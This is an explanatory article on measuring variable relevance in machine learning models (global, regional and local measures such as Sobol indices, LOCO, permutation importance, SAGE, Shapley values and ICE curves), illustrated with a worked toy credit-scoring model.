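# Measuring which input variables matter to a machine learning model: globally, within regions, and for single predictions

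## What it means for a variable to matter to a model

A machine learning model is a rule, fitted to past cases, that turns a set of inputs, called variables, into a prediction. A model that scores loan applications, for example, might use an applicant's income, savings and employment type. A variable matters, or is relevant, to a model to the degree that the model's predictions, or their accuracy, depend on it. Researchers have proposed many measures of relevance. Two sound measures applied to the same model can rank its variables differently, partly because "matter" can mean several things and partly because a variable can determine one prediction and have no effect on the next.

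Fitting a model requires a loss function, which takes a prediction and the actual outcome and returns a penalty, commonly the squared difference between them. The model's error, which statisticians call the risk, is its expected loss over the kind of cases it will be used on. Training searches for a rule with low loss and does not necessarily favour rules that a person could follow.

A single decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that anyone can trace. A random forest grows fifty or a hundred such trees on altered versions of the data and takes their majority vote. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. How much accuracy a single tree gives up varies by task. On a task of sorting letters into 26 classes, the forest misclassified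 3.4% of test cases and the single tree 12.4%, while on a diabetes data set the error rates were 24.2% and 25.3%. Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model achieves it, and relevance measures are tools for that later step.

### A model small enough to read

The loan example is an invented credit model with a known rule, so readers can check any measure against it. Its three variables are income, savings and employment type. Income and savings are independent of each other, and each is uniformly distributed on a scale from −1 to 1. At every level of income and savings, half of the applicants are employed and half are self-employed. The score equals income for the employed and savings for the self-employed. For measures that need an actual outcome, the example uses repayment on the same scale, which equals the score exactly, so the model makes no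 errors.

Applicant A is employed, with income 0.8 and savings 0.6. A's score is therefore 0.8.

All three variables matter in the sense that each appears in the rule. That answer isn't very helpful, and it addresses only one of the questions people have in mind when they ask which variables matter.

### Use, information and causation

A variable can matter because the model uses it, because it carries information about the outcome, or because changing it in the world would change the outcome. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, give a similar list, which they credit to Jiang and Owen: a variable's impact on the model's output, its contribution to predictive accuracy, and its causal effect. They point out that only the causal effect concerns the science rather than the prediction.

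A model uses a variable if its formula ever gives a different output when that input changes and the others stay fixed. How much information a variable carries about the outcome depends on the data, whether or not anyone has trained a model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) separates the information a variable carries by itself from the information it adds to other variables. Suppose the outcome is 1 exactly when two fair coins land differently. Neither coin alone helps to predict the outcome, but the two together determine it. If the outcome instead equals one variable, and a second variable is a slightly noisy copy of the first, the copy is informative by itself but adds nothing once the first is known. A doctor might care about both forms of information, to learn which biomarkers go with a disease and which of them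 the clinic could stop measuring without loss.

Employment type in the loan example is like one of the coins. Scores spread evenly from −1 to 1 among both the employed and the self-employed, so knowing only an applicant's employment type doesn't help predict repayment. Once income and savings are also known, employment type determines the score.

A model can use a variable that carries no information about the outcome, and it can ignore one that does. Ewald and colleagues construct a model that predicts $x_1 - x_2$ in data where $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ and the outcome is unrelated noise with variance 1. Every prediction is zero and the mean squared error is 1. Shuffling $x_1$ among the cases raises the error to 3, so an importance measure based on shuffling would give $x_1$ a value of 2, although $x_1$ carries no information about the outcome. Even the best possible model can ignore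 an informative variable. If one variable sets the average of the outcome and another sets only its spread, the prediction that minimises squared error doesn't use the second variable.

A variable can carry information about a model's predictions even if the model doesn't use it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index. Scores based on the model's own calculation gave body mass index no credit, but scores based on what each variable reveals about the prediction gave it some, because it is correlated with variables the model uses. The second kind of score can help an auditor who fears that a model reconstructs a forbidden variable from permitted ones, because it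 can be above zero even when the forbidden variable is not an input.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether the user wants to be true to the model or true to the data, and support this with an experiment for each. For the model, they trained a predictor of default on loans from the LendingClub site, ranked each applicant's variables, and moved up to ten of them to their average values in order of rank. Rankings by use lowered the predicted odds of default far more than rankings by information. For the data, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes; here rankings by information recovered more of the 40. The loan result is almost guaranteed, because lowering a model's output directly tests which variables the model uses. The gene result is more interesting, but it depends partly on the model, a regression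 that tends to keep one variable from a correlated group and drop the rest. When they fitted a regression that spreads its weights over such groups, those weights already shared the credit among correlated genes.

Researchers still disagree over defaults. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods for single predictions, contrasts two questions: how forcing a variable to a baseline value would change the prediction, and how observing the variable's value changes the expected prediction. It cites Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum as recommending the forced version for almost every purpose, and Aas, Jullum and Løland as favoring the observed version for risk management.

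A model may use a variable, and the variable may carry information about the outcome, without the variable causing the outcome. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who estimates how long each student studied from the student's grade. The estimate may be good, but giving a student extra points will not increase the time they spent studying. In a more dangerous case, which they take from Caruana and colleagues, a model of death from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern in the data was real, and it arose because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. Sending them home because of this pattern would have put them at risk.

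Zhao and Hastie explain when a variable's influence on a model's predictions can sometimes be read as causal. If one varies a single input and averages the model's predictions over the other inputs' values in the data, the resulting curve has the same formula as Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard formula for causal effects. The curve estimates a causal effect if the model predicts well, none of the other inputs is an effect of the variable, and those inputs block every path by which a common cause could link the variable to the outcome. Zhao and Hastie call this a fairly strong requirement. In their example, which uses data on 506 areas around Boston, predicted house prices barely responded to air pollution until it reached a certain level, and then they dropped. Even after assuming that pollution causes none of the other variables, Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop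 is causal.

*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) divides the causal question further, into what happens when one input changes while the others keep their existing values and what happens when the others respond to the change. The two answers would differ in the loan example if part of any rise in income went into savings. The model does not use income for a self-employed applicant, so a rise in income would not change the score if savings were held fixed, but it would raise the score if savings rose too.

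Finally, the fact that one model uses a variable, such as income, does not imply that a good model has to use it. Breiman noted that about 140,000 five-variable regressions can be built from thirty variables, and that many of them may have an error within 1% of the best while relying on different variables.

### Effect, importance and attribution, at three scopes

Measures of relevance also differ in whether they produce an effect, an importance or an attribution. An effect describes how the prediction changes as a variable's value changes, usually as a curve. In the loan example, the score rises one for one with income among the employed and is flat among the self-employed; averaged over everybody, it rises by half a unit for each unit of income. An importance is a single number, usually non-negative, that measures how much the model's accuracy or the variation in its output depends on the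 variable. Examples are permutation importance, which is the rise in error after shuffling the variable, and LOCO, which refits the model without it. Ewald and colleagues limit their guide to measures based on accuracy. They note that measures of output variation use only the model's predictions, not the actual outcomes, so they describe the model and not necessarily the process that produced the data. An attribution is a variable's signed share of one prediction. A's score is 0.8 above the average score of 0, and an attribution method, such as one based on Shapley values, divides that 0.8 among the three variables.

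These answers can differ for the same variable. Employment type has a flat average effect because both groups average 0. But if its values were shuffled, the model would score many applicants on the wrong variable, so its importance is well above zero.

The scope of a measure is the set of cases it covers. A global measure covers the whole input space, a local measure covers one prediction, and a regional measure covers a defined part of the space. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) makes a measure regional by restricting every distribution in its calculation to the region, without changing the rest of its definition.

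Which variables matter depends on whether the question is about all applicants, a group, or one applicant. Across all applicants, income and savings matter equally, and employment type matters because it determines which of them becomes the score. Among the employed, only income matters, because savings doesn't affect their scores and employment type doesn't vary within the group. For A, changing income changes the score by the same amount and changing savings alone does nothing, but switching to self-employment would lower the score from 0.8 to 0.6. The same switch would not change the score of an employed applicant whose income and savings are both 0.8.

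*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which calls regions cohorts, shows the same thing with invented patients. A small decision tree predicts a disease from age and from the fraction of family members who have it. A variable counts as more important if a smaller change in it would flip the prediction. Age is the more important variable across all patients. But both variables are important for young patients with a strong family history, only age is important for young or middle-aged patients with little family history, and neither is important for older patients. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide for the first and last of these groups.

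### Interaction and dependence

In the loan example, answers differ between scopes because the variables interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) build on Friedman and Popescu's definition, under which two variables interact if the model's mixed second derivative in them, squared and averaged over the data, is above zero. If a variable interacts with no others, the model equals a function of that variable plus a function of all the others. The loan model can't be separated this way for income, because income's slope is 1 or 0 depending on employment type. The average curve has a slope of one half, which is wrong for every applicant. Herbinger and colleagues show the same problem in a model of bike rentals, where the average curve doesn't show that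 the hour of the day has different effects on working days and days off.

Variables are dependent when the value of one gives information about the value of another, as when applicants with high incomes tend to have high savings. Dependence is a property of the data, whereas interaction is a property of the model, so either can occur without the other. *GRANITE* illustrates both with the toy model $3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$, where $x_2$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability and $x_4$ tends to follow $x_3$. The average effect of $x_1$ is zero because its slopes of 3 and −3 cancel, but within the region where $x_2 = 1$, its effect is $3x_1$. The variable $x_4$ has no interactions, but its effect depends on how we treat its dependence on $x_3$. The effect is $2x_4$ if $x_3$ varies independently of $x_4$, and it also includes the expected value of $x_3$ given $x_4$ if we account for the dependence.

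### Splitting the loan model into terms

The functional ANOVA decomposition makes interactions explicit. It writes a model as a constant, plus one term for each single variable, plus terms for pairs, and so on up to all the variables together. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, define the term for a set of variables $U$ in a model $F$ as

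$$f_U(x) = \mathbb{E}[F(x_U, X_{-U})] - \sum_{W \subset U} f_W(x).$$

The term for $U$ is the prediction averaged over all variables outside $U$, with those in $U$ held fixed, minus the terms for every smaller set inside $U$. It is the part of the prediction that requires all the variables in $U$ and no others.

In the loan example, the constant is the average score, 0. To find the income term, we fix income at some value and average the scores. Half of the applicants are employed, and their score equals that value. The other half score their savings, which average 0. The income term is therefore half of income, and by the same reasoning the savings term is half of savings. The employment type term is 0 because the average score is 0 in both groups.

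With income and employment type both fixed, an employed applicant scores the full income, and subtracting the income term leaves half of income. A self-employed applicant scores 0 on average, so the same subtraction leaves minus half of income. For savings and employment type, subtracting the savings term leaves half of savings for a self-employed applicant and minus half of savings for an employed one. Nothing is left over for income and savings as a pair, or for all three variables together.

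| Term | If employed | If self-employed | At applicant A | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | income/2 | income/2 | 0.4 | 1/12 |
| Savings | savings/2 | savings/2 | 0.3 | 1/12 |
| Income with employment type | income/2 | −income/2 | 0.4 | 1/12 |
| Savings with employment type | −savings/2 | savings/2 | −0.3 | 1/12 |
| Sum | income | savings | 0.8 | 1/3 |

A variable uniform between −1 and 1 has variance 1/3. Halving the variable divides its variance by four, and flipping its sign for half of the applicants leaves the variance unchanged. The scores are also uniform between −1 and 1, so their variance is 1/3, which equals the sum of the four terms.

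The decomposition can be used at every scope. At A, the two savings terms are 0.3 and −0.3, so they cancel and A's savings has no influence by itself. Among the employed, a fresh decomposition has only an income term, which accounts for the whole variance of 1/3. Over all applicants, half of the variance comes from interactions, and the ranking of the variables depends on how those are counted. If only the single-variable terms count, income and savings get 1/12 each and employment type gets zero. If each variable gets full credit for every term it appears in, all three tie at 1/6.

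Trained models can show the same pattern. Fumagalli and colleagues decomposed the output variance of a model of California house prices. Median income explained almost none of the variance on its own, but it had a strong influence once they included its interactions, above all those with latitude and longitude. They found something similar in a single prediction of a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews. In the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the word "but" lowered the score on its own and raised it once they included its interactions with the other words.

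Adding variances in this way depends on the variables being independent. Suppose a score equals income plus savings, and savings always equals income. Each single-variable term, computed by averaging over the other variable as if the two were unrelated, has variance 1/3, so the terms total 2/3. But the actual score is twice the income, and its variance is 4/3. The missing 2/3 comes from income and savings varying together, so it can't be attributed to either variable alone.

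## Relevance across the whole input space

A global measure gives each variable one number, or one curve, for all the cases a model is meant for. In the loan example, half of the variance of the scores comes from interactions, so any such number depends on how the measure counts them. A pure measure gives a variable none of its interactions, a full measure gives it all of them, and a partial measure gives it a share. Measures also differ in whether they count variance in the model's output or the accuracy the model would lose without the variable. Fumagalli and colleagues sort most of the common global measures by these two choices and by how they remove a variable.

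Their scheme starts from a value function $v(S)$, which assigns a number to every set of variables $S$. Let $F_S(x)$ be the prediction averaged over all variables outside $S$, with those in $S$ held fixed. For a variance measure,

$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}[F_S(X)].$$

For an accuracy measure with loss $\ell$ and outcome $Y$, the value is the reduction in expected loss compared with predicting the average for everybody:

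$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(F_\emptyset, Y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(F_S(X), Y)].$$

The pure importance of variable $j$ is $v(\{j\})$, the value $v$ assigns to that variable alone. Its full importance is $v(D) - v(D \setminus \{j\})$, the amount by which $v$ drops when $j$ is removed from the set $D$ of all variables.

The loan model makes no errors, so under squared error both value functions give the same numbers. Income and savings each have value 1/12 alone, and employment type alone has value 0. Any two variables together have value 1/6, and all three have value 1/3.

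### A variable by itself

Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence (PD) curve in 2001. To draw it for income, an analyst picks an income, writes it into every applicant's record in place of the real one, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this over a range of incomes traces the curve. For variable $j$ and $n$ cases,

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(z) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} F\big(z, x^{(k)}_{-j}\big),$$

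where $x^{(k)}_{-j}$ holds case $k$'s values for all the other variables. In the loan example, the curves for income and savings have height $z/2$, and employment type has only two points, both at 0. Subtracting the average prediction from a PD curve gives the variable's single-variable term in the functional ANOVA decomposition.

To get an importance from the curve, we can measure how much it varies. The first-order Sobol index, which takes its name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is the variance of this term as a share of the output's variance:

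$$S_j = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[F(X) \mid X_j])}{\mathrm{Var}(F(X))}.$$

Dividing 1/12 by 1/3 gives an index of 1/4 for both income and savings, and the index for employment type is 0. The indices add up to 1/2 because interactions account for the rest of the variance.

The counterpart for accuracy is leave-one-covariate-in (LOCI), which trains a model on one variable and compares its error with that of the best constant prediction. In the loan example it gives 1/12, 1/12 and 0. In *xplainfi*, a paper on a software package for importance measures, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) consider LOCI rarely useful for single variables, because it only measures how one variable is associated with the outcome, which simpler statistical tools already do.

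### A variable on top of all the others

The total Sobol index is the expected share of the output's variance that remains once all the other variables are known:

$$T_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(F(X) \mid X_{-j})]}{\mathrm{Var}(F(X))}.$$

When the variables are independent, this equals the combined variance of every ANOVA term that contains $j$, divided by the total variance. Suppose we know an applicant's savings and employment type but not their income. We then know the score exactly if the applicant is self-employed, but its remaining variance is 1/3 if the applicant is employed. The average is 1/6, half of the total variance, so income's index is 1/2. By symmetry, savings also has an index of 1/2. If only employment type is missing, the score is either the applicant's income or their savings, with equal probability. The remaining variance is a quarter of the squared gap between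 them, which also averages 1/6, so all three variables have an index of 1/2.

LOCO, which Jing Lei and colleagues introduced, measures the same kind of loss by training a second model. An analyst fits one model on all the variables and another, by the same procedure, without variable $j$, and then compares their errors on new cases:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}[\ell(F_{-j}(X_{-j}), Y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(F(X), Y)].$$

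In the loan example, the best model without income predicts 0 for every employed applicant and makes no errors on the self-employed, so its mean squared error is 1/6. The best model without employment type predicts the midpoint between income and savings, and its error is also 1/6. LOCO is therefore 1/6 for all three variables.

*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines this idea independently of any particular model. A variable's importance is the difference in predictiveness between the best possible prediction function that can use all the variables and the best one that cannot use this variable. Predictiveness can be the share of variance explained ($R^2$), classification accuracy, or the probability that the function ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Measured by $R^2$, each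 loan variable has importance 1/2, the same as its total Sobol index.

Permutation importance keeps the fitted model and spoils the data. Breiman introduced it for random forests in 2001. The analyst computes the model's error on a set of cases, shuffles variable $j$ among those cases, computes the error again, and takes the difference, usually averaging over several shuffles:

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}[\ell(F(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j}), Y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(F(X), Y)],$$

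where $\tilde{X}_j$ is the shuffled variable. Shuffling income has no effect on the self-employed, but an employed applicant now gets a stranger's income as a score. The expected squared difference between two independent incomes is 2/3, so the overall error rises to 1/3. Shuffling employment type changes it for half of the applicants, and their expected squared error is also 2/3. All three variables get 1/3.

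Permutation importance is twice LOCO in this example, as it always is with squared error, independent variables and the best possible model. The refitted model predicts as well as possible from the remaining variables, whereas the original model uses a random wrong value as if it were correct. Permutation importance therefore doesn't measure how much worse predictions would be without a variable, although people often read it that way. The gap can be much larger under other losses. Ewald and colleagues score a perfect model of the two-coin problem with cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. After one coin is shuffled, the model gives the correct answer zero probability half of the time, so the permutation importance is infinite.

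### Dividing the credit for interactions

Pure measures leave interactions out, and full measures count each of them once for every variable involved. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, shares them out. It introduces the variables one at a time, credits each with the increase in $v$ at the moment it arrives, and averages over all the orders in which $d$ variables can arrive:

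$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in $S$ come before $j$.

Three variables can be added in six orders. Employment type comes first in two of them and adds nothing. It comes second in two, raising the value from 1/12 to 1/6, and last in two, raising it from 1/6 to 1/3. Its contributions of 0, 1/12 and 1/6 average 1/12, a quarter of the total. Income adds 1/12 when it comes first and 1/6 when it comes last. When it comes second, it adds 1/12 after savings and 1/6 after employment type. Its average contribution is 1/8, or 3/8 of the total, and savings has the same average.

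A shortcut for computing a variable's Shapley value is to add its own ANOVA term to an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. For income, this is its own 1/12 plus half of the 1/12 it shares with employment type.

In 2014, Art Owen proposed using the Shapley value with the variance value function. The results are called Shapley effects, and in the loan example they are 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) apply the Shapley value to the reduction in loss and call their measure SAGE. The loan model's SAGE values are 1/8, 1/8 and 1/12, which are the Shapley effects before division by the total variance. Covert and colleagues show that this link holds for any model that is optimal under squared error.

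The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with four properties: the shares add up to the total, variables that always contribute equally get equal shares, a variable that never contributes gets nothing, and the shares for a weighted sum of games are the weighted sums of the shares. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) questions averaging over all subsets, because some subsets predict badly and a variable's average contribution to many poor models may be a weak guide to its contribution to a good one. This is a fair complaint if the question is what a finished model would lose. But a full measure doesn't divide up the total. For example, the three total indices of the loan model add up to 3/2.

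| Measure | Counts | Interactions | Income | Savings | Employment type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | Variance | Pure | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| LOCI | Accuracy | Pure | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | Variance | Partial | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| SAGE | Accuracy | Partial | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Total Sobol index | Variance | Full | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| LOCO | Accuracy | Full | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
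| Permutation importance | Accuracy | Full | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The variance measures in the table are shares of the output's variance, and the accuracy measures are in units of squared error.

Employment type scores zero on one measure and ties for first on the other because it acts only through interactions. It has no single-variable term, but it appears in both of the model's interactions, while income and savings appear in one each. Both results are correct, and more data would not remove the difference.

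This matters to an auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden variable. If that variable were employment type, neither the PD curve nor the first-order index would reveal its use, so the auditor needs a full measure. A total index of zero means that the model's output doesn't depend on the variable if the variables are independent, except perhaps in cases that practically never occur.

### When the model is wrong

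The loan model is perfect, so it doesn't show the difference between measuring variance and measuring accuracy. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts $x_1$ but the outcome is independent of $x_1$, and both $x_1$ and the outcome have mean 0 and variance 1. All the variation in the output comes from $x_1$, so its Sobol indices and its Shapley effect are 1. The model's mean squared error is 2, whereas always predicting 0 would give an error of 1, so the SAGE value of $x_1$ is −1. LOCO is also −1 if the refitted model predicts 0. Permutation importance is 0 because shuffling $x_1$ leaves the error at 2.

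All of these numbers are correct. The model relies entirely on $x_1$, and its predictions would be better if it didn't. But an analyst who saw only the permutation importance could easily conclude that the model ignores $x_1$. The variance measures also don't need outcomes, so a lender could compute them for recent applicants whose loans haven't yet come due.

### Test data and sampling uncertainty

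Importance measures based on accuracy depend on which cases the analyst uses. A flexible model can memorise accidental patterns in its training data, even in variables that are pure noise. Shuffling such a variable in the training data destroys the memorised pattern and raises the error, so the variable looks important. New cases don't contain the pattern, so shuffling the variable there makes no systematic difference to the error. Ewald and colleagues cite a demonstration of this by Molnar and colleagues, and recommend computing importance on test data or by cross-validation.

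Even then, the score is an estimate, and Burk and colleagues distinguish three things it might estimate: the importance of a variable to one fitted model, to the models that a learning procedure produces from different samples, or to the best possible prediction function. For one fitted model, the uncertainty comes from the limited test set and the random shuffles. For a learning procedure, the analyst also has to refit the model on different subsets of the data. Because these subsets overlap, the results are not independent, and ordinary confidence intervals are much too narrow. Burk and colleagues widen the intervals with a correction by Nadeau and Bengio, but they say the coverage is still imperfect.

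Their demonstration shows how much the choice of target matters. They simulate an outcome equal to $2x_1 + x_3$ plus a little noise, and add an unrelated variable $x_4$. They then fit random forests with and without each variable and test the difference in error on held-out cases. The LOCO score of $x_4$ is only 0.004, against 0.75 for $x_1$, but its p-value is about $10^{-33}$, even after a correction for testing several variables. The test compares two particular forests, which do differ, so the tiny p-value isn't evidence that $x_4$ carries information. The forests probably differ because the software's default settings depend on the number of variables, so removing any column, even a useless one, changes how the forest grows its trees.

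Drawing conclusions about the best possible prediction function requires showing that errors in the fitted models don't distort the result. Estimates that rely on flexible models usually inherit some of the models' bias, but Williamson and colleagues prove that their estimate largely avoids this. The best prediction function by definition maximizes predictiveness, and the slope at a maximum is zero, so a small error in the fitted model lowers predictiveness only by roughly the square of that error. If the error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$ as the number of cases $n$ grows, this loss becomes negligible compared with sampling error, which shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. Under some further conditions, standard confidence intervals are then valid in large samples.

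These intervals are not valid for a variable with no importance, which is often the case of most interest. The best models with and without the variable are then the same, so their errors on the same cases cancel, leaving almost no variation for the usual formula to use. Williamson and colleagues avoid this by evaluating the two models on separate parts of the data, which makes the test valid but uses the data less efficiently.

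Testing many variables also produces false discoveries. For exploratory work, Burk and colleagues suggest limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of false positives among the variables declared important. When even one false positive would be a serious problem, they recommend limiting the chance of any. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) adapts Williamson and colleagues' proof to an importance measure meant for limiting the false discovery rate.

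### The cost of refitting

Permutation importance requires only one trained model and some extra predictions. LOCO requires retraining the model once for each variable, or more often if training is random. Computing a Shapley value by refitting requires a model for every subset of variables. Ewald and colleagues use bike rental data with 12 variables, for which LOCO would take 12 refits and an exact Shapley calculation would involve 4,096 subsets.

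SAGE avoids refitting the model. It draws a case and a random order of the variables, and starts from the average prediction. It then reveals the case's values one at a time in that order, fills in those still missing with values from other cases, and credits each variable with the resulting change in loss. The scores are averages over many draws, and their variance is inversely proportional to the number of draws. Covert and colleagues suggest stopping when the largest standard error is about 1% of the range of the scores. They got the same scores by computing SHAP values (Shapley values for single predictions) on the loss and averaging them, but this took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations. SAGE's error bars cover only the approximation error. Burk and colleagues leave them out of their package's inference methods because nobody knows how often such intervals contain the true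 value.

Refitting requires especially heavy computation under Williamson and colleagues' definition, because each refit should come as close as possible to the best prediction function. In practice, this means combining many kinds of models and tuning them all. Ewald and colleagues doubt that this is always worth the effort, and they worry about basing explanations on models with almost unlimited interactions.

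Two newer methods reduce the computation needed for refitting. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) combines Williamson and colleagues' definition with lazy training, in which a neural network's weights move so little from their starting values that the network behaves almost like a linear model in those weights. If training starts from the full model's weights, fitting the model without a variable becomes close to a linear regression. The second method uses a tabular foundation model such as TabPFN, a network already trained on many data sets. It takes the labelled cases of a new data set as part of its input and makes predictions without further training, so refitting it without a variable only requires deleting a column. LOCO then needs far less computation, but the scores describe what the foundation model can extract from the data,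 not how another model, such as one already in use at a bank, makes its predictions.

### What a global score can support

Global scores can help decide which variables to keep, but the right measure depends on the decision. Suppose the lender can collect only two of the three loan variables. The Shapley effects suggest dropping employment type, which has the lowest score, but LOCO shows that dropping any one of the three has the same effect on performance. If the lender can keep only one variable, a pure measure correctly selects income or savings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that the properties that uniquely define the Shapley value don't guarantee that it selects good subsets.

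In practice, scores can still be a useful rough guide. For each of five data sets, Covert and colleagues retrained models on several thousand subsets of the variables and checked how well the sum of the included variables' scores correlated with each model's performance. On a bank marketing data set, the correlation was 0.99 for SAGE, 0.99 for permutation importance and 0.98 for LOCO. On German credit data, SAGE and permutation importance reached 0.96, but LOCO only 0.26. On images of handwritten digits, SAGE and permutation importance fell to 0.49 and LOCO to −0.45, because neighbouring pixels share so much information that removing one hardly matters. This test favours SAGE, which is designed to make sums of scores fit the performance of subsets as closely as possible under a particular weighting. Permutation importance still did almost as well as SAGE on all five data sets, though it needs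 much less computation.

Scientists may want to use importance scores to learn about the world, but a score supports a claim of association only under certain conditions, which differ between measures. Ewald and colleagues show that if both the full and the refitted model are optimal, a nonzero LOCO score means that the variable provides information about the outcome that the other variables don't. A nonzero permutation importance implies that a variable is associated with the outcome only if, among cases with the same outcome, that variable is independent of the others. Employment type fails this condition because, among applicants who repay a given amount, the employed all have the same income while the incomes of the self-employed vary. Employment type therefore has a permutation importance of 1/3 even though it is independent of repayment.

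Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest on the bike rental data, and it explained 90% of the variance on test data. Permutation importance and LOCO both put temperature and season among the top six variables but ranked them differently. Ewald and colleagues interpret the LOCO scores as support for the claim that both variables add information about rentals, whereas a high permutation importance might only mean that a variable shares information with the others. This interpretation assumes that a forest with default settings is close enough to optimal. They also point out that a direct test of independence is simpler if a scientist only wants to know whether a variable is associated with the outcome.

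Global scores can also serve as a first check on a deployed model. Covert and colleagues altered one variable at a time in the bank marketing test data, shifting the month by one or recording the duration of calls in the wrong unit. Each time, accuracy fell and the altered variable's SAGE value changed noticeably. The bank would have seen from the drop in accuracy that something had gone wrong, and from the SAGE values which variable to check.

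None of these scores shows the direction of an effect or which cases it applies to. For example, income has a total Sobol index of 1/2 both in the loan model and in a model that adds income and savings and divides the sum by $\sqrt{2}$. One more unit of income raises every applicant's score by about 0.7 in the second model, but in the loan model it raises half of the scores by one unit and leaves the rest unchanged. A self-employed applicant therefore can't use the index to decide whether to look for a better-paid contract. Winn-Nuñez, Griffin and Crawford (2023), in *A Simple Approach for Local and Global Variable Importance in Nonlinear Regression*, raise the same concern in genetics, where a gene's average association with a disease may hide much stronger effects in some subpopulations.

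Computing both Sobol indices gives some warning of this. Income's first-order index is also 1/2 in the additive model but 1/4 in the loan model, where the gap between its total and first-order indices comes entirely from interactions. *GRANITE* proves that for independent variables, these gaps, measured in units of variance and summed over all variables, equal the average squared difference between the pure and full answers for individual predictions. In the loan example the sum is 1/3, which equals the variance of the scores. For applicant A, income accounts for 0.4 of the 0.8 score under pure counting and all of it under full counting.

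## Relevance at a single prediction

Applicant A scores 0.8, and the average applicant scores 0. Some local measures describe how A's score would respond if one of A's values changed, and others divide the gap of 0.8 among the three variables. The ANOVA terms already give two sets of numbers. The pure effects are the single-variable terms at A, which are 0.4 for income, 0.3 for savings and 0 for employment type. The full effect of a variable is A's score minus the average score when that variable takes random values and the others keep A's values. With random incomes, the score averages 0, so the full effect of income is 0.8. Random savings don't change an employed applicant's score, so the full effect of savings is 0. A random employment type gives a score of 0.8 or 0.6, which averages 0.7, so the full effect of employment type is 0.1.

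Neither set adds up to 0.8. The pure effects leave out A's interaction terms and total 0.7, while the full effects count them twice and total 0.9.

### Changing one value at a time

The gradient at a case is the list of the model's slopes there, one for each numeric variable. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) explained classifiers using the gradient of the predicted probability of the positive class. A variable with a large slope strongly influences the decision at that point, and the slope's sign shows whether raising the variable makes the positive class more or less likely. In the loan example, A's gradient is 1 for income and 0 for savings. Employment type has only two values, so it has no slope, but we can compare A's score of 0.8 with the 0.6 that A would get if self-employed.

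A gradient describes only very small changes. The predictions of a decision tree or a random forest move in steps, so their slopes are zero almost everywhere, and an analyst has to fit a smooth approximation before using gradients. Smooth models can also flatten out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the slope is 0, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

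An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for a single case changes across a variable's whole range. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, draw one by varying that variable, keeping the case's other values fixed, and plotting the model's predictions. A's ICE curve for income is a straight line whose height equals the income, and A's curve for savings is flat at 0.8. The income curve shows what A's score would be at any other income if savings and employment type stayed the same. Neither curve can show that savings would start to matter if A became self-employed.

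Averaging the ICE curves of all cases gives the PD curve, whose slope of one half for income matches no applicant's own curve.

Goldstein and colleagues demonstrate how badly the average can mislead. They simulated 1,000 cases of

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbb{1}[X_3 \ge 0] + \text{noise},$$

so that the slope of $X_2$ is −5 when $X_3$ is negative and 5 otherwise, and fitted a boosted ensemble of trees. The PD curve for $X_2$ was nearly flat. The ICE curves formed two bundles, one rising and one falling.

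Curves that start at different heights can be hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also shift them to meet at one point, usually the lowest value of the variable. Any spread beyond that point comes from interactions. A second variant plots the slope of each curve and, below it, the standard deviation of the slopes. For income in the loan example, the slopes are 1 and 0 and their standard deviation is 1/2 everywhere.

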